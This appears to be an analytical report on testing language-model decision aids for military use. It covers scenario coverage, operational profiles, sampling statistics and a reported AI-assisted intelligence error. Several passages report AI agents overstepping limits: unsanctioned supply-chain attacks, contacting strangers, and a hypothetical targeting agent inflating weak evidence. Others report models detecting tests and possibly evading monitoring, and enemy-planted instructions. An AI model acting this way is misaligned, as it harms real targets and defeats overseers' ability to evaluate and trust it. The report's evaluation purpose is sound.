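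Indirect evidence suggests that decision aids will, in some runs, use forbidden means when a goal is hard to reach by permitted ones. A targeting agent ordered to list 50 targets by dawn, with good evidence for only 30, might treat weak reports as strong ones. No published test shows a targeting aid doing this, but tests that set only achievable tasks would never reveal it. The approval step also needs testing, including what the agent does when the answer to its request is vague, late or automatic.

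### Evaluation awareness

A missile's seeker responds to a ship's heat the same way on a test range as in a war. A language model works from text that often contains signs of a test. If the model recognizes that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, it may behave differently.

*Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026), AISI's technical paper, acknowledges a limit on its own result. Astra's written reasoning often discussed whether its surroundings were simulated, and correctly pointed out mistakes in the simulation. The model may have attacked because the targets looked fake, in which case 29.2 percent overstates the risk to real ones. Or the reasoning may have been an excuse rather than the cause. AISI can't tell which explanation is right and considers the behaviour risky either way. The July incident doesn't settle the question,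 because AISI is also unsure how far those agents treated the internet as real, though their messages did reach real people.

A model can also behave better in a test than in service. METR was somewhat reassured that Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch something worse. If a later model shows far fewer faults, it may have improved, or training may have made it better at avoiding detection. METR thinks testers can't find out which from a conventional test before release, because they would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

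More realistic tests would help, and for some tasks they already exist. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly and colleagues (2026) built scenarios that none of the tested models could reliably tell from real use. They list the limited range of scenarios and models' awareness of being tested among the remaining weaknesses. In another experiment, summarised in AISI's publications list, an agent inside a sealed test environment worked out AISI's name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed part of the institute's research timeline, despite precautions.

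Military exercises usually contain many clues that they are not real, such as invented countries and messages labelled as exercise traffic. Testers can remove many of these clues by feeding the model live reports while nobody acts on its output. They would then see how it behaves on real inputs, but only in the situations that arose during the trial.

### When one success suggests another

Testers can also credit a model with too much. If a navigator plots a good course in the Baltic, an instructor can reasonably expect a decent one in the Aegean, because people who have one skill usually have the related ones. Models don't follow this pattern reliably, even in tests that seem to measure the same thing. Several bodies have tried to measure whether GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra stay within their assigned scope:

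| Test | What counted | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, hard or impossible tasks | Going beyond the authorised target | 48% | 0% |
| AISI, cyber evaluations | Attempting a forbidden or out-of-scope shortcut | 12.6% | No figure |
| AISI, simulated supply chain | Completing an attack | 6.3% | 29.2% |
| AISI, July runs with live internet | Unsanctioned action against real targets | 2.9% (1 run of 35) | No figure |

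OpenAI presented the first result as one sign that Astra was its most aligned model. It also reported that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of 54,000 coding tasks. In AISI's simulation, Astra did worse than Sol. Both results can be accurate, because the tasks, the instructions and the definition of a violation differ. A buyer who had seen only the 0 percent could easily have concluded that Astra stays in scope.

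OpenAI based its test on the Hugging Face break-in, and AISI drew on its own July incident, so both were looking for kinds of failure that people had already seen. AISI says that finding new kinds remains an open technical problem. Red-teaming, the deliberate search for inputs that make a system fail, can widen the range of failures tested for but can't show that testers have found every kind.

The same caution applies to skill at military tasks. A model that summarises clear reports on tank movements well may do badly on garbled ones about air defences, and an average score over both would hide the difference. Richard and colleagues argue that a result supports a claim about the fielded system only to the extent that the system tested, the conditions, the points sampled and the measures all match real use. Testers would need results for each kind of task that the unit will give the model,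 or evidence that performance on one predicts performance on another.

### Does a narrow interface solve the problem?

Engineers can avoid much of this by putting the model behind a narrow interface. Suppose the software gives it a list of detected vehicles and accepts only a priority from one to five for each. The model cannot use what it has learned about hacking or chemistry here, because it has no network connection and the software discards any other output. Testers can also run the exact set-up that units will use, and what the model could do with other tools matters much less.

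The interface limits which actions a model can take but doesn't determine which permitted action it chooses. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose ten targets from a list of 1,000, and a narrow interface would allow all of them. A stricter design might accept only "engage" or "hold", but "engage" is still an attack. Narrowing the output therefore removes whole kinds of failure but doesn't necessarily make the worst remaining one less serious. Richard and colleagues similarly expect the software around a model to constrain its failures without eliminating them.

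Permitted tools can also have uses that the designers overlooked. AISI gave its agents internet access to download software, and some used it to contact strangers. A model can also affect decisions through the text it writes. Many decision aids display a short explanation beside each recommendation, and an officer under time pressure may approve a poor target because the explanation reads well. Inputs are usually hard to restrict too, since a model that ranks targets from intelligence reports has to read whatever those reports contain, including text that an enemy wrote.

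Armed forces mostly buy general-purpose models for their breadth. Agent Network, for example, could hardly do its job if its interface were limited to a menu of five priorities. Each new data source or tool that a unit connects widens the interface further, and the earlier tests don't cover what the model does with the new source or tool.

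## Can scenario tests cover the inputs?

After testers settle which tools and data sources a system will have, they can test only a tiny share of the possible scenarios, so they have to choose which ones to run. Software engineers have faced this problem for decades and have several methods for making a small set of tests stand for a large one. Each method depends on an assumption about the untested inputs.

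### Four ways to choose a few tests

Suppose a bomb-release program must accept altitudes from 5,000 to 25,000 feet and refuse all others. A tester can sort the altitudes into three classes (too low, acceptable and too high) and try one from each. This method, called equivalence partitioning, assumes that the program treats every member of a class alike. That is usually true of conventional software, because the same lines of code handle 12,000 and 13,000 feet.

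Boundary value analysis adds tests at the edges of the classes, here 4,999, 5,000, 25,000 and 25,001 feet. Faults are common at these edges because programmers often write "more than" where they meant "at least". To use the method, testers must know where the edges are.

Designed experiments, such as the seeker's 80 runs, vary several factors at once and fit a formula to the results. This works only if the results change smoothly and few factors interact.

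Combinatorial testing also varies several factors at once, but its purpose is to find failures rather than fit a formula. Testers choose the runs so that every combination of levels for any two factors, or any three, occurs at least once. Such a set of runs is called a covering array, and *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) lists several programs that build one. Testers assume that most failures need only a few factors to coincide, as *TestifAI* (2026), a paper on testing neural networks, explains. If a camera fails when blur and low light occur together, a suite that covers every pair will include that combination.

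The first two methods are hard to apply to language models. No line of code sorts prompts into classes, so testers have to guess the classes from what the prompts mean to a person, and the model may respond differently to two prompts that a person would group together. Karen O'Brien, a former chief evaluator at the US Army Evaluation Center, gives the example of the "reversal curse" in *Advancing the Test Science of LLM-enabled Systems* (2025). A model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" may fail to answer a question that runs from B to A. Testers also don't know where the edges of the classes are.

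### Ten factors for a document assistant

O'Brien's article covers systems that answer questions from a fixed library of documents, a common design. She groups the factors that may change the result under users, prompts, tasks, documents, software and answers. Most of her answer factors, such as consistency, describe the output, so testers can measure them but not set them. But testers can set the number of documents an answer must draw on through their choice of question. The table takes ten factors from her lists and trims or merges some of the levels so that each factor has four.

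| Group | Factor | Levels |
|---|---|---|
| User | Mental workload | Low, typical, high, extremely high |
| Prompt | Background context | Assumed or not, stated or not |
| Prompt | Jargon | Niche term, synonym, synonym that depends on context, acronym |
| Prompt | Typing error | None, in a random word, in a word like "the", in a key term |
| Prompt | Number of instructions | One, two, three, four or more |
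| Task | Kind of thinking | Recall, understand, analyse, evaluate |
| Document | Readability for software | Digital original, good scan, poor scan, mixed |
| Document | Authority | Law, regulation, policy, manual |
| Document | Distracting material | None, relevant elsewhere, hard to rule out, irrelevant |
| Answer | Documents needed | One, two, three or more, several that conflict |

Ten factors with four levels each give 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations. A team testing one combination a minute around the clock would need about two years to cover them all.

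Covering the pairs takes far fewer tests. Ten factors form 45 pairs, and each pair has 4 × 4 = 16 combinations of levels, which makes 720 combinations to cover. Each test covers 45 of them, one for each pair, so the team needs at least 720 ÷ 45 = 16 tests. Ten factors form 120 triples with 64 combinations each, which makes 7,680 combinations. Each test covers 120 of them, so the team needs at least 64 tests to cover the triples.

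Real suites are somewhat larger, because 16 tests can cover all the pairs for at most five factors of this size. A standard design of 64 tests covers every pair of the ten factors, and one of 256 tests covers every triple, though those 256 tests are only one in 4,096 of the possible combinations. Testers also have to remove combinations that make no sense, such as a request to recall one fact that depends on several conflicting documents.

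### What the saving rests on

The 64 tests are an efficient choice if failures come from one or two factors. But the assistant might go wrong only when an acronym with two meanings appears in a poor scan of a manual and the answer needs a second document. This failure requires a particular combination of levels across four factors, and there are 256 such combinations. A suite of 64 tests can contain at most a quarter of them, so it will probably miss this one.

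In *M3-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) measured how much pairwise testing misses on real models. They gave four small open models a picture and a question about it. They disturbed the picture in five ways, such as blur, and the question in five ways, such as typing errors. They applied each disturbance at four strengths, which made 20 × 20 = 400 combinations for each question. Because they ran all 400, they could check what any smaller suite would have missed.

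Two models from the Qwen family passed some questions under every disturbance applied alone. They failed between 26 and 29 percent of those questions under at least one combination of disturbances, although fewer than 0.6 percent of the individual combinations caused a failure. Another model correctly placed a mouse pad on the left when the picture was slightly compressed, and also when "side" was misspelled as "sode". When both changes were made, it placed the mouse pad in the middle.

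This is how many of the vulnerable questions 25 extra tests found, depending on how Wan and Wang chose them:

| Choice of 25 tests | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 43% | 44% |
| Covering array (all pairs) | 53% | 57% |
| Strongest disturbances first | 65% | 68% |
| Order learned from other models' failures | 80% | 80% |

Covering all pairs beat random choice but found little more than half of the problem questions. Starting with the harshest conditions did better, but 11 to 14 percent of the questions that passed all 25 full-strength combinations failed at some weaker setting. A tester who checks only the extremes, as in boundary value analysis, would have accepted those questions.

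The covering array treated the kind and strength of the picture disturbance, and the kind and strength of the question disturbance, as four separate factors. If Wan and Wang had instead used two factors with 20 levels each, one for the picture and one for the question, covering all pairs would have meant running all 400 combinations. A claim to have covered every pair therefore means little unless the testers say how they defined the factors.

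The models have at most 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the commercial ones, and an automated grader marked most of the answers, so the percentages may not carry over to a military system. But about 90 percent of the failures recurred when Wan and Wang ran them again, so most were not random noise. The best method in the table also used information about where earlier models had failed, which suggests that a test organisation should keep its old failure records when it replaces a model.

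Covering arrays also cannot test every text, because each level in O'Brien's lists contains an unlimited number of them. If a clerk types "tnaks" for "tanks", most models will cope. If the clerk swaps two digits in a grid reference, the text is still well formed but points to a different place. Both are typing errors in a key term, so a test with the first would count as covering the second. Physics justified treating neighbouring distances alike for the seeker, but there is no comparable reason to expect similar answers to two texts just because a tester gave them the same label.

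Testers should write several texts for each level, but coverage doesn't help them choose which ones, because rare and daily combinations count equally toward it.

O'Brien warns that even the simplest document assistant has more factors than anyone can test, and advises evaluators to set priorities. Chandrasekaran, Mayer, Frase and colleagues (2025) surveyed test practice for government buyers in *Test and Evaluation of Large Language Models to Support Informed Government Acquisition*. They observe that using one model very broadly creates an "extremely large test universe", and they found no standard technique for measuring whether a set of tests is adequate.

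### Coverage of data and of neurons

Researchers have looked for ways to measure how thorough a test is without relying on hand-written factors. One approach applies the combinatorial idea to data. The Acquisition Innovation Research Center's *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation for AI/ML, Autonomous, and Evolving Systems* (2024), a report for the Pentagon's operational test office, describes a tool called CODEX, whose early code came from work for Project Maven. CODEX lists which combinations of features occur in a dataset. It might show that the training images include trucks and snow but never a truck in snow.

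This measure has some predictive value, as the researchers found that models' performance varied more on test examples whose combinations were missing from the training data. Testers could use that to decide which inputs to test first. But someone has to label the features and divide them into levels, and the report says the right division isn't always clear. It leaves language models, whose training text is mostly undisclosed, to future work.

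Neuron coverage looks inside the network instead. A neuron is a unit that computes one number, and testers count it as activated if some test pushes that number above a chosen threshold:

neuron coverage = neurons activated by at least one test ÷ all neurons

Neuron coverage is based on code coverage, the share of a program's lines that a test suite runs. Code coverage is useful because tests can't reveal a fault in a line they never run. The analogy is loose because a neuron takes part in many different computations, so activating it once checks very little.

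Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, tested whether such measures detect errors in language models. They took 5,000 inputs that a model handled correctly and made two kinds of altered copy, one with small misspellings that left the answer right and one with similar misspellings, such as "medicwne" for "medicine", that made it wrong. A measure that tracks errors should rise much more when testers add the second kind. The difference was only 0.32 percent, so nearly all of the gain in coverage came from the inputs being new. For BERT, a 2018 Google model, the simplest measure at its lowest threshold was already 100 percent on the ordinary inputs alone, so it could not rise further.

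Neuron coverage tracked the variety of the test set in most of the configurations that Ren and colleagues tried, so testers can use it to spot a repetitive suite. When used to guide test generation, it raised the number of error-causing inputs by only 3.35 or 4.56 percent (the paper gives both figures). The largest model in the study was a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama, and newer models might give different results. But a buyer of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini can't see the model's neurons and so can't use the measure.

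*Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (Tambon and Chenouard, 2026) proposes a measure of how much of a written task description a set of tests exercises. When used to guide test generation, the measure uncovered over 30 percent more faults than code coverage did. The tests check programs written by a model, which testers can run like any other program. The method could therefore help with AI-written fire-control software, but it gives no information about a model's own advice.

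### Why agents fit these methods badly

So far the system under test has received an input and returned an answer. Richard and colleagues examine what happens to test methods when the system is an agent. They screened 26 documents, mainly from American, British and NATO bodies, and extracted 240 test practices. They also interviewed a dozen specialists. For each practice they asked what it takes for granted about the system under test, and arrived at eight assumptions in four clusters:

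- **Specifiability:** testers can sort the system's behaviour into classes in advance, list its inputs, and fix the set of tools and platforms it connects to.
- **Stability:** repeated runs are comparable, an old result holds until someone declares a change, and the system's objective stays the same.
- **Composability:** a component behaves in the assembled system much as it did alone.
- **Supervisability:** an operator can follow what the system is doing and has the time and authority to step in.

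Richard and colleagues argue that agents weaken all eight. The three under specifiability matter most for choosing scenarios, because equivalence classes, factors and covering arrays depend on them.

Their example for the first is an agent that recommends how to reassign units across a theatre. It proposes moving a maintenance unit from one support area to another. It also proposes taking away the unit that is screening the main attack, an hour before the attack begins, which would leave the attacking force exposed. A tester who partitions by type of output puts both reassignments in one class and samples one of them, and the test passes if that one is the maintenance unit's.

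A tester could split the class and test moves that affect a screening force separately. That would catch this failure, but only because the tester already knows about it from the example. The agent builds its proposals from units and tasks as it goes, and nobody has a list of all the proposals it could produce. Ten units with four possible tasks each again give 1,048,576 plans, without counting differences in timing. The consequences of a move also depend on everything else happening that day, not just on the move itself.

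The second assumption is that testers can specify the inputs. Richard and colleagues describe an agent that maintains a picture of ships at sea and decides for itself which radars, aircraft and allied reports to query. If testers run it in good and bad weather to measure the effect of weather, the agent may query different sources in bad weather, so the comparison mixes the effect of the weather with the effect of the change in sources. That may be enough for a commander who only needs to know how good the picture is in bad weather, but testers who can't separate the two effects have a weak basis for predicting results in conditions they didn't try. Text that the agent fetches can also contain instructions planted by an enemy, and checking the format of the text won't reveal them.

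The third assumption is that the system's connections stay fixed. In a coalition, an ally's system may join a shared network of agents after testing, bringing its own rules of engagement and classification rules. The list of connected systems that the testers certified is then out of date. Each added tool or agent also multiplies the combinations to test, so the shortage of tests grows as the existing evidence becomes less relevant.

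Richard and colleagues argue from documents and acknowledge the study's limits. They read only public sources, so classified programmes may already have answers. Public documents also underreport the informal skill of test crews. They chose the interviewees from their own contacts. Most importantly, they ran no experiments and mainly inferred the strain on test methods from how agents work. Their reasoning is persuasive, but it doesn't show how often a class of similar-looking outputs includes a dangerous one, or how far test results would mislead a commander in practice.

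### A declared domain, borrowed from automated driving

Makers of automated cars have a similar problem, since no one can list every situation on the road. They limit it by declaring an operational design domain, the conditions in which the car is meant to drive itself, such as certain road types, weather and speeds. They also list the competencies the car needs there, such as giving way to merging traffic. Testers then sample scenarios from the declared domain and can report how much of it they covered. For example, if a maker declares three kinds of weather, four road types and five speed bands, testers can meaningfully claim to have tested all 60 combinations.

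Richard and colleagues suggest doing the same for command systems, by trusting an agent only in a stated role and context. The reassignment agent's domain might let it recommend moves only for maintenance and supply units within one support area, using two named data feeds, and bar it from recommending moves for any unit on a security task, including the screening force. Testers could cover that domain fairly well.

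Software can also enforce some of these limits by checking each proposed action against written rules before it takes effect, but the rules have to refer to things the software can check. For example, "Leave screening units alone" works only if the unit's record shows that it is screening.

Scenario testing is harder to apply to war than to driving for two reasons. A car maker can list the relevant road types, weather and speeds in advance, but nobody has a comparable list for a military campaign, where the relevant conditions include the enemy's intentions and whether reports are true. Unlike the weather, an enemy can also learn a system's limits, and then has every reason to fight outside them.

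A self-driving car can often detect when heavy rain has taken it outside its declared conditions, and hand control back or pull over. A headquarters may not notice that it has left its declared conditions, especially if the enemy is feeding it false reports that look normal, and it can't pause the battle to check.

For these reasons, the method suits a supply planner in a rear area much better than a system such as Agent Network, which is meant to work from campaign planning through to the execution of strikes. Richard and colleagues note that findings from other industries have not been tested in command and control. They propose research into software that would derive test scenarios, including hostile ones, from a declared domain.

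Even a well-chosen domain limits only the conditions of use, and the agent could still receive an unlimited number of different texts under each condition. The domain also helps only if commanders keep to it. In a fast battle, a commander who is short of staff will be tempted to use the agent for the moves that the testers excluded.

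## How can testers predict what the model will be asked?

Coverage ignores how often each kind of request comes up, so testers can't use it to tell a commander how often the system will go wrong in service. For that, they need an operational profile, which lists the kinds of input a system will receive and the probability of each.

### From telephone software to military missions

John Musa, an engineer at AT&T Bell Laboratories, set out the method in *Operational Profiles in Software-Reliability Engineering* (1993). The five steps cover, in order, the customers who buy a system, the types of people who use it, the modes they run it in, the functions they need in each mode, and the individual operations. At each step the developer lists alternatives that don't overlap and gives each a probability. For an office telephone exchange, the result might be 80 percent internal calls, 19 percent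 outside calls and 1 percent changes to the settings.

Testers then draw their test cases in the same proportions. If the schedule runs out, the most common operations have had the most testing. The failure rate that users will see is a weighted average:

failure rate in service = sum over all classes of (share of use × failure rate within the class)

A language model's answers vary from run to run, so testers have to average the failure rate within each class over repeated runs as well as over different requests.

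The US military counterpart is the operational mode summary and mission profile, a document that accompanies the requirement for a major system. The mode summary gives the expected mix of missions and conditions, such as how much of a truck's mileage will be on roads and how much off them. The mission profile describes the events, timings and surroundings of one mission from start to finish. DAU's *Test and Evaluation Master Plan (TEMP)*, guidance from the Pentagon's school for acquisition staff, calls for tests that stress a system to at least the limits in this document, and for some systems beyond them. The guidance therefore sets a minimum severity for tests, in addition to the kind of proportions Musa uses.

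A mission profile for a decision aid could divide a campaign into phases, such as deployment, first strikes and resupply, and estimate what each staff section will ask for in each phase. Nobody appears to have published such a profile for a language model.

### Building a profile for a headquarters assistant

Suppose a headquarters wants an assistant that answers questions from its reports and orders. Testers would first list the people who will use it, such as intelligence analysts, logistics planners, targeting officers and lawyers, and the tasks each does. O'Brien advises breaking every task into its mental steps and ranking the steps by difficulty, because a system may reliably look up a fact but fail to weigh two conflicting facts.

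Then they need real requests, together with the documents behind them. O'Brien describes unscripted "free play" trials, in which users work as they like and testers afterwards tag each result with the conditions that applied. The factors she lists can serve as tags, and testers can add the purpose of the answer and the cost of a mistake. An invented request might look like this:

| Tag | Entry |
|---|---|
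| Request | Which bridges on the northern route will take a loaded tank transporter? |
| User | Logistics planner, 20 minutes before an order goes out |
| Task | Compare facts from several documents |
| Documents | A five-year-old survey and yesterday's damage report, which disagree |
| Right answer | One bridge for certain, and the survey is out of date on the others |
| Use of the answer | A movement order |
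| Cost of a mistake | A blocked route or a collapsed bridge |

Tagging is slow because someone who knows the bridges has to fill in the right answer, but testers can't skip it. O'Brien explains that developers train models on human ratings, which can teach a model to agree with its user. She therefore wants enough test questions where the right answer is "no", the user has a fact wrong, or the documents don't contain the answer. Testers can't identify these requests from a log of raw prompts alone.

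The age of a document matters too, because a profile built only from up-to-date files would leave out outdated intelligence. On 28 February 2026 a strike hit a primary school in Minab, Iran, and killed 157 people, according to United Nations investigators. The Western Journal's *'More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons'* cites a Bloomberg report that Pentagon investigators blamed outdated intelligence, flawed imagery and too much reliance on Maven, the targeting platform. That account comes from unnamed officials and doesn't mention a language model.

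Testers estimate the frequencies by counting the tags, and they have to choose a unit for the count. If they count by request, a clerk who sends 200 formatting jobs a day has 200 times the weight of a targeting officer who asks one question a day. That is right for predicting the number of failures but wrong for predicting the harm, so it would be useful to also count by the decisions that the answers feed into.

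Random sampling will often miss rare requests too. If a kind of request makes up one in 10,000, a random sample of 5,000 has a 61 percent chance of containing none. Experts have to add such cases by hand, for example a report that an ally is about to open fire. Testers can run these cases far more often than the profile implies, as long as they weight them by their true frequency when calculating the overall failure rate. They should also report the results for these cases separately, because a failure with so little weight barely changes the overall rate.

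### Where the requests could come from

The obvious source is the logs of what people already type into military chat tools. TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* reports the Pentagon's figure of more than 1.3 million GenAI.mil users and tens of millions of prompts within five months. Even 100 million prompts would average only about 77 per user, or one every two days. The figures don't divide the prompts by task. The portal's data are unclassified and its stated uses are mostly office work, so testers could learn a lot from its logs about how officers draft memos but little about what a targeting cell asks. Logs also rarely show whether an answer was right or what the user did with it.

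Exercises come closer to war, since a full staff works in its real roles under time pressure. The scriptwriters decide, though, how many reports arrive and how many of them conflict, so the frequencies are partly invented. Wargames involve fewer people and fewer requests, but they are a good source of rare cases because players face decisions that almost never come up in peacetime. Testers can learn from both what staff ask in a given situation, but they still have to estimate how often that situation will arise.

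Civilian data are easier to get than military data. WildChat (2024), for example, is a public collection of about a million conversations that people had with ChatGPT in return for free access. Testers can learn from it how people misspell words, change the subject and persist after a refusal, but not what share of military users' requests will concern air defences.

Secrecy and privacy limit the use of all the military sources. Prompts can contain classified reports, medical details or complaints about a named officer. Pooling them is risky because a large collection would show an enemy what commanders worry about. Testers without the right clearance see either nothing or a copy stripped of the unit names, grid references and local jargon that may cause the failures. According to CNN's sources, different parts of the government use different tools under different rules, so there is probably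 no single log to sample. Test teams inside the armed forces can see more than outsiders, though a team cleared for one command's data may not see another's.

### The same model in peace and war

An invented example shows how much the profile matters. An assistant handles three classes of request. Its failure rate within each class is fixed, and only the mix changes when war begins:

| Class of request | Failure rate | Share in peacetime | Adds to overall rate | Share in wartime | Adds to overall rate |
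|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting and formatting | 0.1% | 90% | 0.09% | 50% | 0.05% |
| Questions answered from documents | 1% | 9% | 0.09% | 30% | 0.30% |
| Judging incomplete or conflicting reports | 10% | 1% | 0.10% | 20% | 2.00% |
| All requests | | 100% | **0.28%** | 100% | **2.35%** |

The overall failure rate rises more than eightfold, from about one in 357 requests in peacetime to about one in 43 in wartime, although the model has not changed. Officers who learned to trust the assistant before the war would have done so on a different mix of work.

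Drafting makes up half of wartime use but causes only 2 percent of the failures, while judging reports causes 85 percent. Halving the failure rate for judging reports would remove 43 percent of wartime failures, compared with 1 percent for drafting.

This also affects how testers should divide their tests among the classes. If they run 1,000 tests in peacetime proportions, only ten will involve judging reports. If the model's true failure rate on that class is 10 percent, there is a 35 percent chance that it passes all ten. Testers who then assumed it never fails at judging reports would predict a wartime failure rate of 0.35 percent instead of 2.35 percent. If they instead run about 333 tests in each class, they can expect about 33 failures in judging reports. They can then weight the failure rates by whatever shares they think likely, and change the shares later without repeating the tests.

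The wartime shares are guesses. Each percentage point of use that moves from drafting to judging reports adds about 0.1 points to the overall failure rate, so a planner can work out a range from several possible mixes. The assumption that the rates within each class stay fixed is harder to defend, because in a war documents get worse, users are tired and deadlines shrink. If these pressures raised the failure rate for document questions from 1 to 3 percent, the overall rate would reach 2.95 percent, and only tests under wartime conditions would reveal that rise.

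### New uses, and a report about a Chinese ship

Users also add classes of request that weren't in the profile. Anyone can type a new kind of question into a chatbot, whereas a radar operator can't easily turn a radar to a new purpose. The Pentagon encourages new uses. The memo that announced its January 2026 AI strategy, quoted in Hindustan Times' *How AI 'almost started a war' between US and China*, refers to "democratizing AI experimentation" among three million personnel "at all classification levels". The version of ChatGPT on GenAI.mil lets staff build custom assistants. Vincent's example is filling out travel forms, but users could build one for almost any job.

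There is a way to estimate how much a profile is missing. If some kinds of request occur exactly once in a sample, the chance that the next request is of a kind not yet seen is roughly

number of kinds seen exactly once ÷ number of requests in the sample

If 40 kinds of request each appear exactly once in a sample of 5,000 tagged requests, the chance that the next request is of a kind not in the sample is about 40 in 5,000, or 0.8 percent. Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good devised this estimate. It assumes that future requests come from the same source as the sample, so it can't predict how often new kinds of request will appear in the first week of a war.

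In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an ordinary-looking request to a chatbot nearly led the US military to intercept a Chinese ship. Lillis and Cohen first reported the case for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (18 September 2026). An analyst in a special operations command asked the chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and wrongly identified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. According to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, the analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, which military officials treated like any other. They prepared to intercept the ship, but called off the operation shortly before it began, after a closer look at the report revealed that AI had helped to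 produce it and that the cargo was wrong.

All of this rests on anonymous sources, and some details have more support than others:

| Detail | Support |
|---|---|
| The military moved towards intercepting the ship | Four sources |
| Armed personnel were preparing to board | Two sources |
| The episode "almost started a war" | One source's opinion |
| What the ship was really carrying | CNN could not find out |
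| Which chatbot the analyst used | CNN could not find out |
| Official confirmation | None |

The Pentagon didn't answer CNN. An official later told The Daily Beast, for *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*, that the department does not comment on specific intelligence reports. The Western Journal credits the story to the Department of War, but the official's reply doesn't confirm it. Perfil's *Estados Unidos estuvo a punto de abordar un barco chino* (2026) notes that the ship's name and the exact date are not public, and that too little is known to judge whether a boarding would have led to a clash.

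CNN couldn't establish whether the tool was a commercial or a government product. The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* mentions the GenAI.mil portal as a possibility but says this is unclear. That portal is unlikely, because its models are cleared only for unclassified data and the chatbot drew on secret signals intelligence. A model on a classified network is more likely, unless the analyst broke the rules, but there is no public evidence for either.

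According to The Western Journal's source, Justin Lynch of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank, said the chatbot wasn't designed for targeting and probably shouldn't have been used this way. That is a fair reading of the press reports, but the tool hasn't been identified, so its intended purpose can't be confirmed. The request itself would not have looked unusual, because such tools are meant to answer questions about documents. According to Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune*, a Romanian account of the CNN story, one source said similar errors had happened before in the intelligence community. Several sources thought young analysts were especially likely to trust the tools.

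A profile that sorted requests by activity would have put the analyst's two requests under document questions and formatting, the two safer classes in the invented example. Testers could have scored the formatting request as a success because the AI produced a report in the proper form, even though that form made the error harder to notice. To see the danger, testers would have to label what each answer was for and follow the chain of requests through to the finished product.

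A model's alarms are also less reliable when real cases are rare. Suppose, in another invented example, that one ship in 10,000 carries nuclear parts, and that a model always recognises them but wrongly flags 0.1 percent of innocent cargoes. Among 10,000 ships, it will flag the guilty one and about ten innocent ones, so about ten out of eleven alarms are false. If testers use 1,000 manifests, half of them from guilty ships, they can expect 500 correct alarms and less than one false one. The alarms are more reliable in the test only because guilty ships are 5,000 times as common in it as at sea.

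### When an enemy chooses the input

Nobody has suggested that China or Iran caused the mistake about the ship, but an enemy who wanted such a mistake could plant a false manifest where the model would find it. An enemy looks for the inputs the model handles worst and sends more of them. This makes an operational profile less reliable, because its weighted average assumes that the share of each kind of input doesn't depend on how badly the model handles it.

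In the invented wartime mix, conflicting reports make up 20 percent of requests without any deliberate effort by the enemy. An enemy who learns that these reports confuse the assistant can produce more of them. If every request were of this kind, the failure rate would be 10 percent. It could go higher still, because 10 percent is an average over many texts, some of which may cause failures nearly every time, and an enemy who finds one can reuse it. If one wartime request in 100 drew on a planted text that always misled the assistant, the overall failure rate would rise from 2.35 to about 3.3 percent, and the enemy would presumably aim the text at an important decision.

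The enemy still has to find such a text and get it into the right database. Finding one may be easier if, as a former senior US official told CNN, the government's internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick". A hostile intelligence service could then practise on the public version, although a text that works there might fail against a military version with different instructions and documents.

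Weapons testers already deal with enemies who adapt. According to DAU, they base a realistic test environment on an official threat assessment and measure performance against countermeasures that an intelligence agency has validated. Testers can make a fairly complete list of jammers and decoys because these have a limited range of power and shape. They can't do this for misleading texts, but they can still report results for each method they list, such as how often the assistant repeats a false claim from a planted manifest. A commander can use that figure without knowing how likely the enemy is to try that method.

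## How much can statistical sampling prove?

If testers can sample requests in realistic proportions, they can calculate how strongly a run of successes supports a claim about the failure rate. The calculation takes a few lines and works the same way for a missile, a car or a chatbot. Showing that failures are uncommon takes relatively few tests, but showing that they are very rare takes an enormous number.

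### What a clean record supports

Suppose a system fails on a fraction p of requests, and each trial is independent of the others. The chance that n trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers look for the largest p that would still leave a reasonable chance of a clean record, and by convention they set that chance at 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

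p ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, if a system has no failures in n trials, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/n. So 3,000 trials without a failure support a claim that the rate is below 0.1 percent.

Whether 0.1 percent is good enough depends on how much people use the system. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) gives the conversion: expected failures equal the number of queries times the failure probability. For a headquarters assistant that receives 5,000 queries a day, it works out like this:

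| Clean trials | 95% upper limit on failure rate | Failures this still allows |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 50 a day |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5 a day |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | One every two days |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | One every 200 days |

To show that a system will fail less than once on average over some period, testers must run three trials for every request it will receive in that period, with no failures. For a system that receives 5,000 requests a day, covering one year takes about 5.5 million trials.

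The 95 percent confidence level means that a system with a failure rate of 0.1 percent or worse would get through 3,000 trials without a failure at most one time in 20. That protects the buyer only if the contractor gets one attempt. If a contractor keeps submitting systems that fail 0.1 percent of the time, and testers draw 3,000 new trials for each, the contractor has a better than even chance that at least one of the first 14 systems will pass without a failure.

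One failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to 6.3/n. A team that sees one failure would therefore need about 4,700 trials in total to make the 0.1 percent claim.

### Older results from cars and aircraft

The same arithmetic applies to testing self-driving cars. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a study for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far these cars would have to travel to show that they were as safe as human drivers, who had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in the United States. A fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that its death rate was no higher. That would take 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.

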